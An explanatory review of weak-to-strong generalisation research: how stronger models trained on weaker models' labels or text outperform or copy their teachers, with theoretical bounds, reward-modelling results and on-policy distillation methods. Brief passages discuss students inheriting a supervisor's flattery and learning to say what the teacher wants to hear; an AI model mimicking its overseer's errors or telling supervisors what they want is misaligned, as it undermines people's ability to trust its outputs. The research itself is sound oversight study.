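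EleutherAI suggests that naive fine-tuning "may already be close to eliciting everything the strong model 'knows'" about these tasks. The ceiling model often did better still, so if this suggestion is right, the ceiling model must have learned something new from the ground-truth labels, and elicitation alone could not close all of the gap that PGR measures.

Other researchers have recovered much less of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days refining four published methods on small open models and recovered 23%.

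### Reward modelling

The results were weakest on the third task, the closest to how developers align their models. It is much like using an earlier model's rankings to train the reward model for its successor. Naive fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20% even when the gap in compute was smaller. The confidence loss did not solve the problem. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

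In the conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that comparing replies may be an unfamiliar task for a base model. Pretraining includes many science questions and film reviews, but it may do less to teach a model which of two assistant replies a person would prefer.

They tested this with generative fine-tuning. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst. They left out the rankings, so the student became familiar with the material without learning which replies were better. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the rise reflects better use of the weak labels as well as a better-prepared student.

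Also stopping training at the best possible point, chosen with ground truth, brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, comparable to the results on the other two tasks. It is not entirely clear how far the preparation counts as weak supervision, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. The student may have learned useful information from them that a weak teacher could not have supplied.

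This makes the original 10% look somewhat pessimistic for a real successor, because developers normally fine-tune a model on good replies before turning it into a reward model, rather than starting from a pure base model. But even 40% would leave most of the gap open, and a developer without ground truth could not choose the best point to stop training.

More recent work on open reward models had mixed results. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to teach models with 8 billion, on six datasets of human and AI preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The students had already been post-trained and the gaps between teacher and student were small, so the set-up was closer to one model generation training the next than most of OpenAI's experiments were. With naive fine-tuning, the student beat its teacher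 in nine of the twelve combinations of model family and dataset, and all three failures involved Qwen. The confidence loss did better than naive fine-tuning in six combinations and worse in the other six.

Gains on one dataset did not always carry over to another. After naive fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback dataset, the Llama student was more accurate than its teacher by 1.74 percentage points on new UltraFeedback examples and 5.79 points on HelpSteer3, but by only 0.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

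A high PGR could also be misleading. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of more than 1,500%, because its teacher was within about a tenth of a percentage point of the ceiling. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same student was less accurate than its teacher.

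## Why can a student outperform the teacher it is trained to copy?

In principle, a student that could represent any pattern would reproduce its teacher, errors included, if it trained for long enough on enough weak labels. This happens in some mathematical models of the process. For example, in the model from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the student fits a linear formula with p adjustable numbers and becomes an exact copy of its teacher once it has p labels.

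Demski suggests that a student does not usually copy its teacher exactly because it may have to be much stronger than the teacher to do so. A stronger model cannot necessarily represent everything a weaker one can. Suppose a weak model considers only two possibilities, a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and gives each a 50% chance. Flips sampled from it one at a time look like those of a fair coin. A stronger model may have more hypotheses and still lack "fair coin", in which case it cannot match the data. Demski compares this with game emulators, which need far more powerful hardware than the old consoles they reproduce.

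But a student that fails to imitate its teacher does not necessarily improve on it. It might treat the teacher's mistakes as random noise and make about as many of its own. An explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation has to show why the student avoids the teacher's errors while keeping what the teacher got right.

### Errors that are expensive to copy

Demski compares this to learning from a textbook full of misprints. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the misprints, and so learns much as they would from a corrected copy. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a precise version of this idea, with one assumption about the data and one about the student.

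The assumption about the data, called expansion, is that the examples a teacher gets wrong have many close neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, that it gets right. The assumption about the student, called robustness, is that it usually gives neighbours the same answer. Suppose a teacher marks a favourable film review as negative because it contains the word "horrible", but marks several paraphrases correctly. A robust student that copied the mistake would also mark the paraphrases as negative, so it would match one of the teacher's labels but miss several others. Training therefore pushes the student towards the correct answer.

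For examples that share the same true label, and a student that always treats neighbours alike, the resulting bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α · (1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half, and c measures how strongly the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the student disagrees with the teacher 10% of the time, and c is 0.8, then the student's error rate is at most 8%. Without expansion, the bound would be 20%.

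Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it learns nothing else. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text.

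On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4%, across five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. Estimated expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and the theory predicted an improvement only for the negative ones. These estimates came from a randomised search, because checking every relevant set of examples would take too much computation. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the rule could not label, although it had trained on none of them.

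This explanation covers mistakes surrounded by correct answers. But if a teacher praises every poem a user shares, good or bad, its labels for similar cases are all wrong in the same way, and the student can copy them and still be consistent.

### Disagreement and gain

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) derive how much a student gains. Their models predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. The distance D(f, g) between two functions is the average squared difference between their predictions, and a model's error is its distance from the true function. Training keeps the student's pretrained representation fixed and selects only the function applied to it, usually the network's last layer.

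The theorem has three assumptions:

- Training finds the function closest to the teacher's among all those the student can express.
- These functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. A linear last layer meets this condition.
- The truth is in the set. The teacher's function need not be.

Call the teacher w, the trained student s and the truth t. Now move a small fraction ε of the way from s towards t. Convexity guarantees that the student could also express this new function. Since s was already the closest available function to w, the new one can't be closer:

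D(s + ε(t − s), w) ≥ D(s, w)

Expanding the square on the left and cancelling D(s, w) gives

2ε · E[(t − s)(s − w)] + ε² · D(t, s) ≥ 0

where E is the average over inputs. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero leaves E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. The teacher's error can be expanded in the same way, by going from w to t through s:

D(w, t) = D(s, t) + D(s, w) + 2 · E[(t − s)(s − w)]

The last term is zero or positive, so dropping it gives the result:

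D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student is the projection of the teacher onto the set of functions the student can express. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth therefore meet at a right angle or wider, so the bound is a form of Pythagoras' theorem.

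The result holds even with unlimited data and perfect training, because the improvement comes entirely from the student's inability to express the teacher's function exactly. If the student can express it, the closest function is the teacher's own, and both the misfit and the gain are zero.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result in which the truth lies slightly outside the set, at a distance δ, which adds a term of order √δ to the bound. If δ is 0.01, √δ is 0.1, which could cancel the 0.08 gain in the example. Another added term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

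In experiments with artificial data and three sets of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. On one set, Lipop, the simple form of the bound failed for all eight teachers the researchers tried. With the best teacher, for example, the bound (the teacher's error minus the misfit) was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. The student with the lowest bound was still the most accurate.

Disagreement can also mean that the student is less accurate than its teacher. When the researchers swapped the two models so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when pretraining data was scarce, because the simpler model then had the better representation. A developer therefore can't conclude that a successor has improved on its teacher just because it often disagrees with it.

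Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also covers classification. The result assumes that the functions a strong model can learn form a convex set, which they note is often untrue. For classification, they relax this assumption by averaging k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

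### Which errors the student can represent

In these results, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use this to show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. For a student that projects the teacher's answers onto what it can express,

student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

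where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one example, the teachers in two situations have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the teachers' largest errors lie mostly outside what it can represent, and 6 when they lie inside. The second student is worse than its teachers, although they are as accurate as the first student's.

A developer cannot tell whether a student has outperformed its teacher without correct labels. Li and Cai construct two cases that have the same inputs, teacher's answers and trained student, and differ only in the correct answers. The student's error is 3 lower than its teacher's in one case and 1 higher in the other.

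### Training time and the number of labels

A student that could represent all of its teacher's errors may still outperform the teacher if training stops early enough. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second learns. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and has learned the true function as well as it can with them. The student has infinitely many neurons and learns only from the teacher's answers.

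Any function in this model breaks down into components, from broad patterns to fine detail. After training for time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component of the teacher's function, where ψ is larger for broad patterns. Suppose ψ is 1 for a broad pattern that contains the truth and 0.01 for fine detail that contains many of the teacher's errors. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the pattern and only 5% of the detail. At t = 500, it has learned over 99% of both and is nearly a copy of the teacher.

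If the truth contains only one kind of pattern and training stops at the right time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. On a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01. No stopping time can improve on the square. The gain can be smaller if the truth combines broad and fine patterns, because they may need different stopping times. The right time depends on the truth, which fits the experimental finding that choosing it requires ground truth. The results for ReLU, a standard type of neuron, depend on an unproved assumption about the random features, though simulations match the results closely.

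*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. Its artificial data resembles images in which a dog's face is an easy clue and its tail a hard one. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy clues, so it is right half the time when an image contains only hard ones. Many images contain both, and the teacher labels these correctly from the face. From these images, the student can learn that the tail also indicates a dog, and then recognise dogs when only the tail is visible. The proof requires a large enough share of images with both clues.

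When data is abundant, this student reaches almost zero error early in training, while many of its answers still differ from the teacher's labels. In experiments, training it further until it matched every label raised its error close to the teacher's. When data is scarcer, the student fits all the labels partly by memorising irrelevant details of the images. It still does well on new images if it was trained on enough of them, but does badly otherwise.

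Zeinalpour and Najafi show that improvement is possible without early stopping. They train their students to completion and vary the number of labels and the student's width, meaning its number of features. In one of their set-ups there are 400 inputs, of which 20 carry the signal. The teacher has 16 features and the student 320. Their formulas give the following predictions:

| Number of weak labels | Does the student beat its teacher? |
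|---|---|
| Below about 45 | No |
| About 45 to 143 | Yes |
| About 143 to 650 | No |
| Above about 650 | Yes |

When there are fewer labels than features, the number of labels limits how much of the teacher's function the student learns. The student loses the signal if it has too few labels and picks up the teacher's errors if it has too many. When there are fewer features than labels, the student's width sets this limit instead, and extra labels only reduce random variation. More labels can therefore help or harm the same student. If there are more than 400 labels and more than 400 features, nothing is filtered out and the student copies the teacher exactly.

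In this set-up, the student can outperform its teacher only if it has more features. But Zeinalpour and Najafi found that a student could also outperform a teacher with the same capacity and training method. Their teacher had learned from noisy data, and a limited number of its labels passed on more of the signal than of the noise. With 400 inputs and moderate noise, the student began to outperform its teacher at about 17 labels.

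### Recognising a concept the student already has

We can learn little from these models about the role of language models' pretrained knowledge, which is central to Burns and colleagues' informal explanation. In Awano and Suzuki's proof of elicitation, pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small group of features, so the number of examples the student needs depends on the size of that group and not on the total number of inputs. But the proof applies only if the teacher is fairly accurate, and the teacher's errors limit how closely the student can match the true feature.

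Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about naive fine-tuning. They treat a strong base model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas or styles of explanation. The teacher's labels come from the right concept but contain errors. In one experiment, the concept was talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

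Naive fine-tuning passes on both the persona and the errors. Before training, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After training on Falcon's replies, it promised in pirate style to help with the rhymes and gave none. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, when the teacher's labels are biased, the error after naive fine-tuning is at least

(1/(1+η))² · teacher's error + (η/(1+η))² · base model's error

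plus a further term that is never negative. Here η sets how strongly training holds the student to its starting point, and errors are measured against the ideal aligned model. With η at 0, the student keeps the teacher's whole error. With η at 1, it keeps at least a quarter of the teacher's error and a quarter of its own original one. No setting removes both.

This result is consistent with Charikar and colleagues' theorem, though it seems to contradict it. Somerstep and colleagues' student can express the teacher's biased function exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

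Their alternative uses the weak labels only to identify the concept. They put some of the teacher's replies in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the other questions, and fine-tune it on these new answers. GPT-3.5 then named Paul Newman and still wrote in pirate style. In their theory, the error from picking the wrong concept falls exponentially as the number of examples grows, though more slowly with a weaker teacher. This result assumes that the model treats the examples as independent evidence.

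On mathematics problems, naive fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 substantially worse, while fine-tuning on the refined answers improved it. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student outperforms both its teacher and its own version before fine-tuning. This is a stricter test than a positive PGR, because a strong student may outperform its teacher from the start.

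### When copying takes over

Most of these explanations depend on something being limited, such as the number of labels, the training time or what the student can represent, and removing the limit can remove the gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Dan Busbridge and colleagues, in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually drove weak-to-strong gains towards zero, even when the student had much more capacity.

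Making the student stronger should eventually have the same effect. Demski argues that as the gap grows, the student will at some point learn to mimic its teacher. He notes that human pupils often learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear, even though they aren't far more capable than the teacher. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend, that larger students copied fewer errors. Both could be true. A larger model understands the task better, but it is also better able to represent another model's mistakes. The first difference may have mattered more over the range that OpenAI tested, and the second could matter more at wider gaps.

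Errors that follow a simple rule are the easiest to copy. Suppose a teacher always prefers the longer of two replies. Length is easy for any student to represent, and similar cases get consistent labels, so even a small student could learn the preference from a few examples. Demski adds that mimicry also becomes easier if the student has already seen the teacher's text in pretraining.

Elicitation is limited even when the student does not end up mainly copying the teacher. Demski argues that if elicitation works by bringing out behaviour that resembles something in the pretraining data, it should reach roughly the best performance found there, which in many fields is that of the best humans. Going further would depend on how neural networks happen to generalise beyond human examples.

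Demski proposes limiting the teacher's influence directly. Ordinary training treats a teacher's answer as fact. A softer update might only double the odds that the answer is right, for example from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%. This only slows the mimicry, because ten examples that each double the odds of a claim multiply them by 1,024. Demski therefore suggests making each further example count for less, so that the total influence stays bounded. If the first example multiplied the odds by 2, the next by √2, and each later one by the square root of the factor before it, the total could never exceed a factor of 4. Demski admits that the formal details are unfinished, and does not expect the proposal to make superhuman performance more likely.

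### Teachers and students of adjacent generations

Two successive models from one developer are likely to share much of their pretraining data, architecture and training methods. The successor can then represent many of the earlier model's errors, so the theory predicts that the misfit will be small, the gain will be modest and the successor will inherit a larger share of the mistakes. A good teacher may leave fewer mistakes to inherit, but its accuracy does not show how many of them the student will copy.

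Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity between teacher and student reduces the gain. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, the similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, for multiple-choice questions, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

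Researchers paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. The more similar a teacher and student were on a task, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Similarity therefore seems to matter apart from that difference, but much less than the first correlation suggests. The study does not establish that similarity causes the smaller gains.

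These teachers began ahead of their students, as an earlier model often does: the students averaged 75.1% before training and the teachers 79.2%. Training on the teachers' labels brought the students to 82.5%, and training on ground truth brought them to 86.3%, so PGR calculated from the averages is about 0.46. The weakly trained student was right in 71.9% of the cases where its teacher was wrong and the model trained on ground truth was right, which fits elicitation. But it was also right in 42.2% of the cases where its teacher was right and the model trained on ground truth was wrong, so it had learned something from its teacher that elicitation doesn't explain.

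This is encouraging for adjacent generations of models, because the earlier model may have learned things in post-training that its successor's base model has not, and the successor may know things from new pretraining data that its teacher does not. Gains should be largest where the models' knowledge differs most, and smallest where they have the same gaps.

AI models may increasingly share blind spots. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, to exclude similarities caused by distillation or by continued training of the same model. Their finding therefore does not cover successive models from one company, which have more reasons to make similar mistakes.

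Li and Cai's results suggest that a developer choosing among several earlier models should judge them by how well their students perform. This requires some correct labels, but the number needed depends on the number of teachers, not the size of the student's representation. With five possible teachers, the best way to combine them depends on at most four unknown quantities. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes full fine-tuning of a language model.

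## What happens when a stronger model learns from a weaker model's written output?

The experiments so far mostly trained students on labels, with one verdict or number per example. An earlier model usually gives its successor much more, such as a written solution to a mathematics problem. The solution can run to thousands of tokens, and a student trained to imitate it learns to predict every one.

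Written output gives the student more information than a label does, but it is also riskier because it includes the teacher's reasoning as well as its verdict. A student that learns from yes-or-no labels can still reach the verdict by its own reasoning.

### How copying can make a strong student worse

Besides passing on the teacher's limits, even correct text can harm the student because it differs from what the student would write. Park and colleagues give a small example from a competition problem. Their 8-billion-parameter student was about to write the total, 2016, directly. The smaller teacher's training favoured a different next token, which led to 252 + 504 = 756 and then 756 + 1260 = 2016. Both routes are valid, but a student that imitated the longer one would learn to take steps it does not need.

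*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a related problem. A student that trains only on a teacher's text practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. When people use the student, it continues from its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has seen no examples of how to recover, and its errors can build up over a long answer. The company compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice faces. With a weak teacher, the student instead trains on situations it would have avoided.

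Training on finished text can harm a model even when the teacher is no weaker than the student. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own replies, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate (the size of each training step). The suggested explanation is that any finite batch of replies differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so each update changes the model a little and it is soon training on text it would no longer write.

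### When a weaker model's text helps anyway

A smaller model's text can help a larger model a great deal if the smaller model is better at the task. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had been through reinforcement learning and an 8-billion-parameter student that had not had the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's output raised the student's average on four mathematics competitions from 17.0% to 45.7%, slightly below the teacher's 48.8%. On three programming tests, where the two models started much closer together, the student's score rose from 57.6% to 59.7%, also below the teacher's 61.5%.

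A student can improve more when the teacher's wrong answers are discarded. Park and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes the student only on teacher solutions whose answers a program has verified. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 48.6% on a mathematics competition and two kinds of logic puzzle, while its 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 44.0%. The same student trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.4%.

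Weaker models also take less compute to run. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), Hritik Bansal and colleagues gave a weaker and a stronger model the same amount of compute for writing solutions. A model with 9 billion parameters can write about three solutions with the compute that a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. The weaker model's solutions covered more of the problems and were more varied, but more of them reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter model learned more from these solutions than from its own. Because the comparison held compute equal, it does not show that a single solution from the weaker model is as good as one from the stronger.

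The amount of text also matters. The 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues set out distillation scaling laws, which predict a student's performance from its size, its teacher's performance and the amount of training text. Students in the study gradually lost their advantage over the teacher as they trained on more of its output. A student therefore has the best chance of passing its teacher by plain imitation when it is larger and trains on a limited amount of text.

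### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation avoids unfamiliar text by having the student write it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt.
2. The developer runs that reply through the teacher, which writes nothing but gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point.
3. Each token x receives the score log teacher(x) − log student(x).
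4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new replies.

Suppose the student wrote a token it had given a 40% probability. If the teacher gives that token 10%, the score is log(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.69. The average score over the student's own replies is the negative of D(student ‖ teacher), which is the divergence used in ordinary distillation with the two models swapped.

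Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. A larger teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began each mistake in the reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. The scores measure how closely the student's choices match the teacher's, not whether those choices are correct.

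The main attraction of on-policy distillation is efficiency. It scores every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole reply. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, who tried both methods on the same kind of student. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher reached 74.4% after 1,800 hours.

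The method can also restore skills that a model has lost. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and general chat. The model's accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with general chat prompts. The instruction score recovered to 83%, and accuracy on company questions rose further, to 41%. The original model knew less about the company than its student did, but it was still better at following instructions, the skill that the chat prompts exercised.

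### Pulled down to the teacher's level

On-policy distillation removes the problem of unfamiliar text, but the student still learns to imitate the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the mathematics score of SIA-Lab's student model fell while it learned from a smaller, weaker teacher, even though it trained entirely on its own replies.

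Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave a cleaner example by having a model learn from an earlier version of itself. Their student, JustRL-1.5B, is a version of R1-Distill-1.5B improved by reinforcement learning on mathematics. With R1-Distill-1.5B as its teacher, the student lost all the gains from that training. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar decline with the same pair of models even when the teacher scores only the opening part of each reply.

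Li and colleagues then replaced the teacher with R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student. The student's score still fell to almost the same level as before. The two teachers had learned from the same data in the same way, and they favoured nearly the same tokens in the student's replies. When the researchers made R1-Distill-1.5B the student, it learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B, but with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher it closed more than 80% of the gap between them. From these and other tests, they conclude that a teacher must reason in a style compatible with the student's and have learned something the student has not.

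A student that starts behind its teacher usually improves quickly and then levels off. In the competition mathematics experiment by Park and colleagues, on-policy distillation raised the student's average to 39.4% during training, less than a point above its teacher. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics competitions. Students with more parameters than the teacher barely exceeded its score or fell short of it. One with 14 billion parameters rose from 27.3% to 56.2%, while those with 8 billion and 30 billion finished about five points below the teacher.

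Long replies cause further trouble because the teacher has to score text that has drifted away from anything it would write. Li and colleagues measured this by having a teacher finish the student's solutions. The teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best with replies of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000.

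### Transferring the change instead of the model

The behaviour of a weak model trained with reinforcement learning reflects both what it learned in that training and the limits of its size. Several recent methods try to separate the two by comparing the model with its version from before the training. If the training made the weak model more likely to check its work, the strong student should become more likely to check its work too, however often the weak model now does so.

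The comparison has a basis in the theory of reinforcement learning. Developers commonly reward a model for good replies and penalise it for moving away from its starting version. If r(y) is the reward for a reply y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

after(y) = before(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by before(y) and taking logarithms gives

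log [ after(y) / before(y) ] = r(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the log-ratio ranks replies exactly as the reward did. Two saved copies of a small model therefore contain a record of the reward that trained it, though only an approximate one because real training stops short of the ideal result.

Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation, or W2S-OPD, adds the change to a frozen copy of the student's own starting version. For each possible next token x, the new target is

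target(x) ∝ student(x) · [ after(x) / before(x) ]^α

where α sets how strongly to apply the change, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The student then learns from this target by on-policy distillation.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "check", which starts a check of the working, and "answer", which goes straight to the result. With α at 1, the calculation is:

| | "check" | "answer" |
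|---|---|---|
| Weak model before reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% |
| Weak model after reinforcement learning | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio, after/before | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Strong student at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Student × ratio | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| New target, rescaled | 86% | 14% |

Ordinary distillation would lower the student's 60% to the weak model's 50%. This method raises the student's probability to 86%, because the weak model's training multiplied the odds of "check" by four. Setting α to 0.5 would only double the odds and give 75%, while setting it to 2 would multiply them by 16 and give 96%.

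Feng and colleagues propose Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), which uses the log-ratio as a reward instead. In the example, the reward would be +0.92 for "check" and −0.47 for "answer". A penalty discourages the student from moving far from its starting version. In the ideal case, the reward and penalty together lead to a target of the same form, with a weaker penalty corresponding to a larger α.

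Weak-to-strong preference optimisation, by Zhu and colleagues, came first and uses existing text, such as replies from a preference dataset. For each reply, it measures how much the weak model's log-probability changed during the weak model's own training. It then trains the student so that γ times the student's change matches the weak model's. With γ at 0.1, the student's log-probability is meant to change ten times as much as the weak model's.

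### Which changes carry over

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on conversation. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference data raised its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 2.4 to 4.0. Transferring that change to a 7-billion-parameter model raised the larger model's score from 39.7 to 49.6, whereas training the larger model directly on the same data left it at 39.3. Preference training did not improve the performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but transferring the change from that model still raised the larger model's score to 45.0. Small models may therefore learn preferences that they are not capable enough to act on.

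The gain depended on the student's earlier training. When the researchers tried to turn a pretrained model directly into an assistant, using the difference between the small model's base and instruction-tuned versions, its Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. In the main experiment, the method changed how the student replied much more than what it could solve. The student scored 77.9% on a set of school-level maths problems both before and after.

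The later methods aim at mathematics and code. The table gives their average percentage scores, with the students' scores before and after training.

| Source of the change | Student | Test | Weak teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| The same | R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
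| The same | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on a 4B model (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | Code | 61.5 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Difference between a 4B and a 0.6B model (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | Code | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| Difference between a correct and a wrong hint to a 4B model (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 14.9 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
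| The same | Qwen3-8B | Code | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B are the clearest cases of a weaker model improving a stronger one, because both were ahead of the teacher before training. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-7B gained 8.3 points and Qwen3-4B gained 3.2. The largest gain, from 17.0% to 51.8%, is less surprising because the teacher, though smaller, started far ahead of that student, so most of the gain was catching up. The student finished only three points ahead of the teacher, and on code it stayed slightly behind.

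Yu and colleagues found smaller gains when every source was weaker than the student. Using the difference between two off-the-shelf models of different sizes added six points in mathematics and about one in code. Contrasting a correct hint with a wrong one added 1 to 1.5 points, but this method requires a correct solution to base the hint on.

Answer checking also contributed to the other mathematics and code results. Direct-OPD does not check answers while the student trains, but the small model's reinforcement learning had already rewarded correct ones, and the log-ratio transfers the effect of that reward to the student. These experiments show that gains in mathematics and code can transfer from a small model to a large one. They provide much less evidence about tasks where nobody can check the small model's answers, or about safety and honesty, which Zhu and colleagues did not examine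 in depth.

Learning from a smaller model appeals to developers because small models take less compute to train. Feng and colleagues needed about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, and about 320 hours to do the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. Transferring the small model's change to the large one took another four hours on eight processors. On AIME 2025, the large model did better with this transfer than with direct reinforcement learning of comparable duration, provided the small model had trained for at least 600 steps.

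### When the signal becomes unreliable

A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. If training raises a token's probability in the weak model from 0.0001% to 0.001%, the ratio is ten, four times the ratio for "check" in the example. The weak model would almost never write that token before or after training, so the increase may mean nothing. A stronger student can easily write text where this happens often.

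Feng and colleagues found that training on longer replies made this worse. In one test, students that trained on replies of up to 2,000 tokens averaged 48.8% on AIME 2024 and 2025, while those that trained on replies of up to 6,000 averaged 45.6%, even though their behaviour had moved further in the direction of the weak model's change. The best penalty strength also varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean a better student. The researchers therefore adjust the penalty automatically during training. W2S-OPD is similarly sensitive to α. If α is too low, the student does worse than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and if it is too high, the student's scores fall on most tests.

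Hou and colleagues try to tell useful changes from accidental ones by using a third copy of the weak model, saved halfway through its reinforcement learning. Suppose the odds of "check" rose eightfold in the first half of training and then halved in the second. The overall change is fourfold, as in the example, but the method ignores it because the odds moved in opposite directions in the two halves. A change gets full weight when both halves move the odds in the same direction, and partial weight when they agree only partly.

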